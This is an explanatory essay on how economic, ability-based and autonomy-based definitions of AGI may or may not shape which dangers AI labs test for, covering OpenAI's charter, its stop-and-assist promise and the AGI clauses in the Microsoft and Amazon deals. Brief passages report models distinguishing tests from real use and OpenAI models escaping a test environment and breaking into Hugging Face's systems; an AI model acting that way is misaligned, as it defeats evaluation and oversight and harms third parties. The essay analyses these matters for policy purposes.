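# How defining AGI by economic value shapes which risks labs measure

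## What AGI can mean, and how a definition could steer safety testing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with roughly human or greater general ability, though there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek have all said they intend to build it, according to METR's *AGI*, a short overview by a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Leading AI companies test their models before release for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or making biological weapons, and add safeguards based on the results. How a company defines AGI might influence which dangers it tests for, but it might equally have no influence if laws and known threats already determine what it tests for.

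### From an arms-race paper to a product launch

The earliest known use of the term AGI is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would push rival states into arms races that none could safely stay out of. Gubrud defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds the human brain "in complexity and speed", gathers general knowledge and reasons with it, and can replace a human mind almost anywhere in industry or the military. Such a system did not need to be conscious, only able to do things like run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle. This ability to replace people was also what worried him. He wrote that people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and resist, whereas an automated war machine would go into action "without delay or resistance".

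Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and Goertzel learned of it only years after he had begun using the term himself. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for a less controversial name. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though he conceded that no real system is ever totally general. The term now referred to breadth of mind and had lost its earlier connection to the arms race.

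The word's meaning has since shifted further, and many people now use it for superhuman intelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that a system's level of ability is separate from its generality. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another researcher, thinks AGI has not yet been achieved, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

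The argument reached the general press in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed the term as irrelevant marketing. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported two kinds of objection. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney questioned the use of economic value as the measure. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she saw no reason why it should mark the threshold of general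 intelligence.

### Paid work, abilities and independent action

Most definitions belong to one of three kinds, according to what someone would have to count in order to apply them.

An economic definition measures AGI by paid work. The best-known example is OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "economically valuable work". METR also lists versions that use money directly, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Such definitions tie an abstract debate to something people care about, but market value is an odd measure of a mind. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that a system can displace a worker just by being cheap and scalable, even if it doesn't match human thought, and that it can also match human thought in areas where nobody pays for it.

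A breadth definition uses mental abilities instead. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from a psychological theory of human cognition and set the performance of a well-educated adult as the standard in each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research institute RAND, reports that GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57% by this scoring. Language models drafted most of the review, and its human authors checked and revised it. Long-term memory was among the worst gaps, and on a definition like this, strength in mathematics does not make up for it.

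Defining AGI by autonomy means judging a system by how long and how independently it can pursue a goal without human direction. The terms are also unsettled here. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no accepted definition of "agent", and they treat autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, as only one of five dimensions of being an agent. OpenAI's description of agents emphasizes completing tasks on a user's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process.

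Many definitions mix these units. The charter's definition includes "highly autonomous" systems as well as valuable work, so Aguilera Briones classes it as a hybrid, adding that it gives no condition for verifying the autonomy. METR's working definition covers most non-physical work at expert level and brings in duration by including projects that last months. Gubrud combined general knowledge with usefulness in factories and armies. The mixture matters for safety because a system can meet one part of a definition without meeting the others. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system might qualify as AGI economically and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns. A lab that measured only the economic part would then announce AGI without having learned much about that danger.

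### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones shows most systematically that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. The paper's framework, DAF-AGI, sorts definitions into five families and uses each to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper reconstructs this claim from a common argument, and its evidence dates from 2024 and 2025.

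| Family of definition | What it counts | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Output on a chosen set of tasks | Can pass | The claimant may pick favourable tasks |
| Economic | Replacement of paid workers | Undecided | No evidence of broad replacement |
| Capability levels | Depth and breadth on a graded scale | Fails | Systems rank as "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI |
| Psychometric | A full profile of mental abilities | Fails | Serious deficits, notably in long-term memory |
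| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Fails | The best 2025 competition entry solved 24% of puzzles that people find easy |

Much of the disagreement comes from the words "well-educated adult". The psychometric standard requires a system to match such a person across the whole profile of abilities, while someone who counts task output needs only to show that the system beats that person on many tasks. Because both use the same words, a claim based on task output sounds more impressive than the easier test it meets would justify.

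These verdicts deserve some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, with no second rater, and says this makes the exercise a plausibility argument. The evidence also comes from different systems. The puzzle score comes from competition entries, while the psychometric profile describes OpenAI's GPT models. Some of the evidence is also out of date. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from the same puzzle programme, in the standard setup, and 99.9% in OpenAI's own setup, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning between requests. The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to real office processes, so the definitions still lead to different verdicts even though the scores have changed.

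Definitions based on autonomy, which are not among the five families, have the same problem. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra can work alone for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, and for 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. Anyone who defined AGI as a full day's independent work would have to choose a success rate before judging whether a system qualified.

### How labs test for danger

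In safety testing, a capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or what its use leads to. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses as evidence a capability evaluation that puts an AI agent inside a simulated company network and records how far it gets through a 32-step attack.

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of a dangerous capability at which the lab must apply safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to automate whole cyberattacks against reasonably well-defended targets. If a model reaches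 that threshold, stronger protections must be in place.

Labs publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its safety tests and safeguards. For example, METR cites a finding from OpenAI's o1 system card that graders preferred AI-written instructions on chemical and biological weapons to experts' plans 72% of the time.

Tests for dangerous abilities seldom give a clear yes or no, but a lab that doesn't test for an ability has no results to assess. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a lab may miss a dangerous ability even when it tests for it.

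### The steering hypothesis and its rival

The steering hypothesis holds that a lab's definition of AGI influences which risks it measures. The most direct route is through the tests that labs build. A company that wants to know how near it is to AGI will fund tests that track its progress, and its safety team will have those tests at hand when it needs evidence. If the goal is paid work, the company will build tests of spreadsheets, legal memos and code. Evading oversight is not paid work, so a test of that ability needs some other sponsor. Aguilera Briones adds, from the sociology of rankings, that public measures change the behaviour of those they measure.

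A definition could also decide when safeguards begin. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) sketches a rule under which enhanced monitoring would start once a system scored above 60% on a weighted measure of breadth and above 0.75 on an index of how stable its abilities are. The developer would then have to provide quarterly assessments and reports on training data and design. The cut-offs are only illustrative, but under any rule of this type, a system with narrow but dangerous skills could stay below the threshold.

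A definition of AGI could also steer safety testing through governance promises. A charter or contract may oblige a company to act only once AGI exists, in which case whoever controls the definition controls whether the company has to act. Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them. If they are right, the hypothesis becomes harder to test, because a commercial interest could shape both a lab's definition and its choice of tests. The two would then match even though neither caused the other.

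On the rival explanation, the definition of AGI matters little, because threat models, laws and incidents set the tests. A threat model is an account of who might cause a harm and by what steps. Anterola and colleagues show how one can lead to a threshold. For each route of attack they estimate a year's expected harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from each success. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, succeed in 5% of them and do $10 million of damage each time. The expected harm is $50 million. An AI model that doubled their success rate would add another $50 million, and a regulator could set a limit on that addition. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the model is AGI.

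Legal pressure also focuses on severe harm. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul require thresholds for severe risks and don't mention general intelligence. Incidents add pressure too, since companies' security teams have caught criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyber operations. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind respond to specific capabilities because, as Sarma and colleagues explain, dangerous capabilities may arrive before AGI under any definition.

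The two explanations overlap when labs test whether AI can automate AI research. Anterola and colleagues base their threshold for this ability on the pace of AI progress, without specifying a particular route to harm. Sarma and colleagues also list the automation of AI research among the definitions of AGI. A lab that runs this test could therefore be following a threat model or measuring how close it is to its goal, and the test alone is not enough to tell which.

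Two predictions can still separate the explanations. If definitions steer testing, labs with different definitions should test for different severe risks. According to Huxiu's article, OpenAI defines AGI by economic value, DeepMind by a profile of cognitive abilities and Anthropic by the acceleration of research. Yet Anterola and colleagues find that all three labs use the same categories of cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, which favours the rival explanation. The thresholds within those categories vary more. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm and OpenAI's on what the model can do, while Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no cyber threshold, though the company still runs cyber evaluations. The comparison contains no evidence that the definitions caused these differences.

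The steering hypothesis also predicts that if a lab changes its definition of AGI while laws and threats stay the same, its safety tests should change soon afterwards. The rival explanation predicts that they should change only after a new law, a serious attack or a jump in a dangerous capability. In principle, this is the better way to tell the two explanations apart, because it compares a lab with its own past. In practice, a new definition tends to come with a new model, and a stronger model is a reason to change the tests however the lab defines AGI.

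## OpenAI's charter: AGI as economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter is a one-page statement of the principles the company says it will follow in pursuing its mission. Willison (2026), a programmer who traced how OpenAI's website has described AGI over the years, dates the charter to April 2018. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter still uses this wording, so the definition cannot explain changes in OpenAI's safety tests, though it could explain what those tests leave out.

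OpenAI has not always used this definition. An OpenAI essay about preparing for AGI referred instead to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which drops both the autonomy and the paid work. By May 2025 OpenAI had returned to the charter's wording, which it gave as its definition in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general about the company's plans to restructure. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) still attributed the economic definition to OpenAI.

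### What the words cover

The words "highly autonomous" exclude a program that translates better than any translator but needs a person to set up and check every job. But OpenAI does not specify how long a system must work alone or how much help it may have. Under a literal reading of the plural "systems", a thousand narrow programs could together meet the definition if each beat people at one occupation, even though none had any general ability.

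"Outperform humans" could refer to the average worker, the best specialist or a person who also has AI tools. It could also refer to quality, speed or cost. An AI that drafted slightly worse contracts than a good lawyer for a hundredth of the price would outperform the lawyer on cost but not on quality, and many clients would choose it.

The phrase also concerns what a system can do, so OpenAI could meet its own definition with a model that no customer had used and that had replaced no workers. Aguilera Briones applied a stricter test by looking for evidence that AI had broadly replaced paid workers. If ability is enough, AGI arrives earlier, and outsiders have more trouble checking a lab's claim to have built it because wages and hiring have not yet changed.

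"Economically valuable work" leaves at least three things unsettled, and whether it includes physical work makes the largest difference. Suppose physical tasks earn 45% of all wages and desk work earns the rest. Software without a robot body that beat people at just over half of desk work would cover about 28% of wages, so it would beat people at "most" work only if physical work is excluded. If physical work counts, the software would have to beat people at more than 90% of desk work, since 50 ÷ 55 is about 0.91. METR avoids this question by limiting its working definition to non-physical work.

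A count of work based on wages gives no weight to unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a child, even though a nanny would be paid for the same hours. Economists can put a price on unpaid hours, for instance the cost of hiring someone. If those hours were counted, a machine would have to be good at a great deal of cooking and caring before it outperformed people at most work.

Crime is the case closest to safety testing. A ransomware attack can earn a lot of money, but few people would call it valuable work, because it takes that money from a victim and creates nothing. Companies do, however, pay security testers to use the same skill to break into their networks with permission. A test built around paid jobs could therefore show that a model can hack, but not whether it would hack without permission or how much damage it could do if it did.

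### How falling prices change the meaning of "most"

Whether AI outperforms people at "most" work depends on how tasks are weighted, and weighting by hours can give a different answer from weighting by wages. Suppose 40 out of 100 workers earn 60% of the wages, and all 100 work the same hours. An AI that outperforms only those 40 meets the definition by wages but not by hours.

Even after settling on money, the person counting has to choose whose prices to use. Let w be a task's share of the total, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let a be 1 if AI outperforms people at the task and 0 if it does not. The definition then requires

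Σ a × w > ½

where the sum runs over all tasks. The shares depend on prices, and AI changes prices.

In a hypothetical economy, people spend $100 a year, all of which goes to wages. They spend $60 on tasks that AI can learn, such as bookkeeping and programming, and $40 on tasks that it cannot, such as nursing and plumbing. AI then takes over all the tasks it can learn, and the price of that work falls by 90%. People buy more than three times as much of it, but their spending on it still falls to $20. They spend the other $80 on nurses and plumbers, who are now busier or better paid.

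| | Today | After AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of the automated work | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Units people buy | 60 | 200 |
| Spending on the automated work | $60 | $20 |
| Spending on work that people still do | $40 | $80 |
| Automated share of all spending | 60% | 20% |

An AI might outperform people at 60% of work, weighted by today's economic value, and so meet the charter's threshold of "most." If the AI then makes bookkeeping cheap, bookkeeping counts for less of the total, and the AI's share might fall to 20%. It would no longer meet the threshold, even though it is as good at bookkeeping as before.

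Both sets of weights can give strange answers. More than half the people in England once worked in agriculture, so by the weights of that time farm machinery took over most work long ago, though nobody thinks a combine harvester is close to AGI. Under old weights, fifty years of ordinary software automating one task after another could also add up to AGI without anyone noticing. New weights could rule out AGI in a world where AI did all office work for almost nothing and only human manual work still paid well. Similarly, someone in 1800 who learned only farm machinery's share of spending today would have concluded that it would hardly matter.

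Today's weights seem better for estimating how many livelihoods a new system threatens, since they reflect what people now earn. The new weights are more useful for judging whether people still have an economic role after the economy adjusts. OpenAI has no stated rule for choosing between them. A company could use today's weights to announce AGI sooner, or wait for the new ones to delay an obligation.

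### Levels and growth rates

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale with five levels. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, described them as follows:

1. Chatbots that can hold a conversation.
2. "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. AI that helps with invention.
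5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. The scale did not include AGI, and Goldman could not tell whether it belonged at Level 4, at Level 5 or beyond. The charter's definition of AGI combines autonomy with economic value, but the scale separates them by placing agents that act two levels before AI that can replace an organisation. If AI develops in that order, the dangers of independent action would arrive well before the full economic effect.

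The scale is now mostly of historical interest. Curi and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI announced it had reached a more recent milestone, its goal of an "automated research intern".

In a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI and proposed economic growth of 10% a year as the real benchmark. At that rate an economy doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Statistical agencies measure growth, so a lab cannot meet the benchmark by choosing favourable tasks. But growth is a poor guide to when safeguards should start, because it depends on how fast companies adopt AI, how much electricity they can get and what regulators allow. A model might be able to do most jobs, or help someone make a biological weapon, for years before growth reached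 10%. A profit target has the same weakness, and it also depends on how much competition a company faces.

### The promise to stop competing

The charter also contains an unusual promise, often called the stop-and-assist commitment. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It would work out the details case by case, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

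This makes a safety commitment depend on the definition of AGI. Suppose forecasters give a rival a 60% chance of outperforming people at most work within two years by today's wage weights, but only a 25% chance by the weights that would apply after prices adjusted. OpenAI would have to help the rival in the first case but could keep competing in the second. The forecast is harder still if AGI is a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Greg Brockman called it in September 2026 according to techtrenches.dev, because nobody can put a probability on reaching a spiritual concept.

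The promise is also narrow. It does not apply while OpenAI is ahead, or when the rival is reckless, even though a reckless rival would make the race most dangerous. Excluding such a rival is sensible, since helping it would only speed it up. But OpenAI would then be judging a competitor's values when it had most to lose from judging them favourably.

The charter does not specify who would make that judgement. Goldman quotes OpenAI as stating that its board decides when "we've attained AGI", but that concerns the company's own systems, not another lab's prospects.

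In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the original nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the state's conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee must approve the company's actions. On other issues, Delaware law requires the directors to balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others the company affects, as OpenAI explained in its letter to California.

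A decision to stop competing could count as a safety issue, in which case the directors must not consider what it would cost investors, or as a business decision, in which case they have to. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how broadly it interprets "safety and security". The committee does have some power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested delays to models. But Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, so nearly all the directors who might overrule the company also help to run it.

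### Whether the promise still stands

OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise or published a new interpretation of it. The restructuring formally strengthened it, because OpenAI agreed with California to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar condition among the commitments that Delaware obtained. Neither state addressed the promise specifically or set a test for when it would apply.

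OpenAI's newer statements suggest otherwise. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company's work without defining AGI or mentioning the promise. He did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. Altman did not say that his principles replaced the charter, so that conclusion goes too far. Still, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that June that the five new principles guided its work.

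In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, but little public sign of how the company regarded it. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the promise in its first annual report on its mission, which had not yet appeared, and to describe any preparations for acting on it. That same month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving over what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI to build systems that people might be unable to control, the kind of race OpenAI had in mind when it wrote the promise.

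By the end of November, OpenAI was describing competition more favorably. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so they were not arguing for an unrestricted race. But stepping aside for a rival is hard to reconcile with the view that competition protects the public.

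*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026. If they all slow down together, none has to decide which is closest to AGI or whose values deserve help. Altman's principles similarly would have OpenAI pause because of unsolved problems, not because a rival is nearing AGI. The promise now looks dormant, and the commitments that have replaced it do not need a definition of AGI.

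### Value is not danger

The economic definition suits OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A machine that could do most paid work would affect nearly everyone's income and bargaining power, whatever was going on inside it. A model also can't meet the definition just by doing well in exams. The definition draws attention to a political danger that a test of mental abilities would miss. Whoever owned such systems would need few employees, and employees' ability to refuse to cooperate is one of the limits on power. OpenAI committed in the charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

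Wages are a bad measure of harm. Bookkeeping earns a lot of money across an economy and endangers almost nobody. Designing new pathogens could kill thousands, but very few people earn a living from it, so it adds almost nothing to the total that decides whether AI outperforms people at "most" work. A model could therefore acquire this skill without getting any closer to AGI under the charter.

Wages also don't measure whether people can control a model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 AI agents took part, and that OpenAI needed a week to realise its own models were responsible. No employer would have paid for that work, and it happened before OpenAI's leaders began to speak of an "AGI era". In September the company's chief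 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He was worried about whether people can direct and supervise a model, which can't be judged from its share of paid work.

A system that met the charter's definition of AGI would probably be dangerous, since a system that outperformed people at most jobs would presumably outperform many security testers and biologists too. But dangerous abilities may arrive before any system meets that definition, so a lab that waited until then to look for danger could start too late.

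According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of ability in biological and chemical research, cyber operations or AI research. The list omits mass unemployment and the concentration of power, the dangers that an economic definition of AGI makes most obvious. This suggests that the charter did not guide OpenAI's choice of severe risks.

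## The Microsoft contract: AGI as a trigger for money and rights

In July 2019, fifteen months after publishing its charter, OpenAI made a deal with Microsoft under which some of Microsoft's rights would end when AGI arrived. The two companies spent nearly seven years renegotiating what each would lose if AGI arrived and who could announce it. The terms they published in April 2026 no longer mentioned AGI. Some of the earlier terms are known from the companies' announcements, and others from journalists or from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

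### A licence that stopped at AGI

OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner, according to Willison's history of the clause. The licence would exclude AGI, but the announcement gave no test for recognising it.

The contract defined AGI, and the public first saw the definition when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in the Musk trial in spring 2026. As quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it follows the charter's wording but has "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems", so many narrow programs together could not count as AGI. The definition is otherwise as vague as the charter's.

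At first Microsoft had little to lose from a declaration of AGI. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in the Musk case reproduced by FindLaw, describes the original deal. Microsoft invested $1 billion and agreed to build a supercomputer in return for an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one OpenAI model. Amendments in 2021 and 2023 expanded Microsoft's rights, so each time it had more to lose.

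According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would declare AGI too early. GeekWire found in the court exhibits that Microsoft could block other major decisions, such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure, because it had contributed 85% of the limited partners' money. If Fortune is right, that veto did not cover a declaration of AGI.

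OpenAI could have declared AGI early and kept its best technology for itself or sold it to someone else. But Microsoft would then have had less reason to keep paying for supercomputers, so OpenAI had reason to wait while it needed the money. Microsoft benefited from delay, though it did not depend entirely on the licence. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from its cloud computing service, Azure.

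The clause also meant that scientific opinions about AGI could have legal consequences. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft scientists wrote that it could "reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Musk quoted them in a complaint, republished by HackerNoon, alleging that OpenAI had already reached AGI. If he was right, Microsoft's licence did not cover GPT-4. The clause evidently didn't stop Microsoft's scientists from publishing their opinion. The court never settled whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

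### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included a financial test for AGI, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Neither company announced the test.

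Evidence from the Musk case supports the size of the figure. According to the court's ruling, Microsoft had rights to up to $20 billion of OpenAI's profits for its 2019 investment, $12 billion for its 2021 investment and $60 billion for its 2023 investment. The total, $92 billion, matches the target in a January 2023 memo that Microsoft's board saw, according to California Insider's reporting from the trial. Other early investors could account for the rest. The evidence linking the profits to AGI is weaker. The court summarised the 2023 changes to the collaboration agreement as more computing capacity and wider rights to OpenAI's technology, and did not mention a test for AGI.

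The threshold may also have been rising. The $60 billion was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, so if the test followed what investors could claim, AGI became harder to reach every January. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. By then, five increases would have raised the $60 billion to about $149 billion and Microsoft's total to about $181 billion. A system that could have passed the test in 2024 might therefore have failed it in 2029.

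The test mainly protected Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end the licence by citing impressive exam results. The Decoder adds that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost much less from an early declaration than one would expect from the clause. OpenAI still had some discretion because the test concerned the ability to generate profits, so a system that had not yet earned anything could pass based on a forecast. This may be why Microsoft reportedly still feared a premature declaration.

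A system's profits can be unrelated to the danger it poses. Suppose OpenAI builds a biology model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen capable of killing thousands. Only 200 laboratories have a use for it, and each pays $50,000 a year, for a total of $10 million. Even if the model cost nothing to run, it would need 10,000 years to earn $100 billion, so it fails the test.

In another hypothetical case, OpenAI builds an accounting program that keeps household budgets and fills in tax forms. It contains no biological knowledge, cannot write software and runs only when a user asks. It has 500 million users and makes a profit of $4 a month from each, or $24 billion a year. It would reach $100 billion in a little over four years and pass the profit test without endangering anyone.

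The accounting program would probably still not have counted as AGI because, according to The Decoder, the agreement also required systems to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work, with profit as an additional condition. That extra requirement doesn't change the result for the biology model, which remains "pre-AGI" technology, however dangerous it is, because it cannot make enough money. The AGI clause therefore leaves Microsoft's licence to the model intact, though either company's safety rules might prevent a sale.

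A financial target could influence OpenAI even without a definition of AGI. In 2022, the goal people at the company mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue, according to GeekWire's description of notes by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders needed to see that figure before investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales efforts and its business with other companies. If its tests also favoured paid work in those years, pressure from its main investor would explain that at least as well as the charter.

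### An expert panel

In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder recalls. Two months later his company signed a new agreement with Microsoft in which a great deal still depended on it. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would still declare AGI itself, but that an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The published terms would have changed as follows:

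| Right or payment | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive | Continue through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Continue until 2030 at the latest | End when the panel verifies AGI |
| Access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) | Exclusive to Azure | Azure's exclusivity ends |
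| OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft | Continues | Ends when the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology to build its own AGI | Subject to limits on computing power | Limits no longer apply once OpenAI declares AGI |

OpenAI therefore gained from an early declaration of AGI, while Microsoft gained mostly from a late one. Microsoft's new stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI reduced this conflict a little, because for each dollar of revenue share OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft could recover up to 27 cents through the value of its stake. A declaration would also free Microsoft from the computing limits.

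Satya Nadella's preferred benchmark for AGI was 10% economic growth. If the contract had used it, Microsoft would probably have kept its rights for years. Nadella therefore had a commercial reason to prefer a demanding definition, just as OpenAI had one to prefer an easier test, though this doesn't make his argument wrong.

The panel addressed Microsoft's fear of a premature declaration, but outsiders could not judge how it would work. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. They had not said, for example, whether the $100 billion test still applied. The published terms also gave the panel no power to declare AGI on its own, so if OpenAI built a system that met the definition but chose not to declare it, the panel would have nothing to verify.

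None of the published terms made the AGI declaration depend on a safety test. The closest was a promise of "appropriate safety guardrails" for Microsoft's use of models after AGI, but OpenAI did not describe the guardrails or explain who would decide whether they were appropriate. Because the invented biology model was not AGI, the promise would not cover it, even though the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

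The limits on computing power make more sense as a way to stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's work to overtake it than as a safety measure. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, so limiting it could serve either purpose. But these limits applied only to Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology, and they would end when OpenAI declared AGI, which is when a safety limit would seem most useful.

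Another term newly allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". Such criteria could keep dangerous models from the public or protect Microsoft from competition from free models. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, and the announcement did not connect them to AGI.

The agreement could also have reduced outside access to OpenAI's most advanced systems. The confidential research that Microsoft could use included models intended only for internal deployment or research, and Microsoft would lose its rights to these once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft was a business partner, so its access was no substitute for independent safety testing. But it was one of the few outside organisations with such rights, and the published terms did not provide for anyone to take its place.

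### Amazon's redacted milestone

On February 25, 2026, The Information reported that Amazon was negotiating to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. Sharma writes in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Amazon and OpenAI announced the investment two days later. GeekWire examined the securities filings and found the same two amounts. Amazon could buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but it would have to buy them if OpenAI made a stock market filing or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. After a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon would have five business days to complete the purchase. The public filing omits the definition of that event. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

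Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the secret milestone was not AGI. But read literally, his remark rules out only new deals that AGI would end. The Information described a condition under which AGI would trigger a payment, so his statement and that report could both be true. The filing doesn't settle whether the milestone was AGI.

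An AGI milestone would have given OpenAI another financial reason to declare AGI early, and that reason would be strongest when investors had the least confidence in the company. Amazon could buy the shares voluntarily if they looked like a good investment, but if OpenAI's prospects worsened and Amazon wanted to wait, a declaration might force it to pay.

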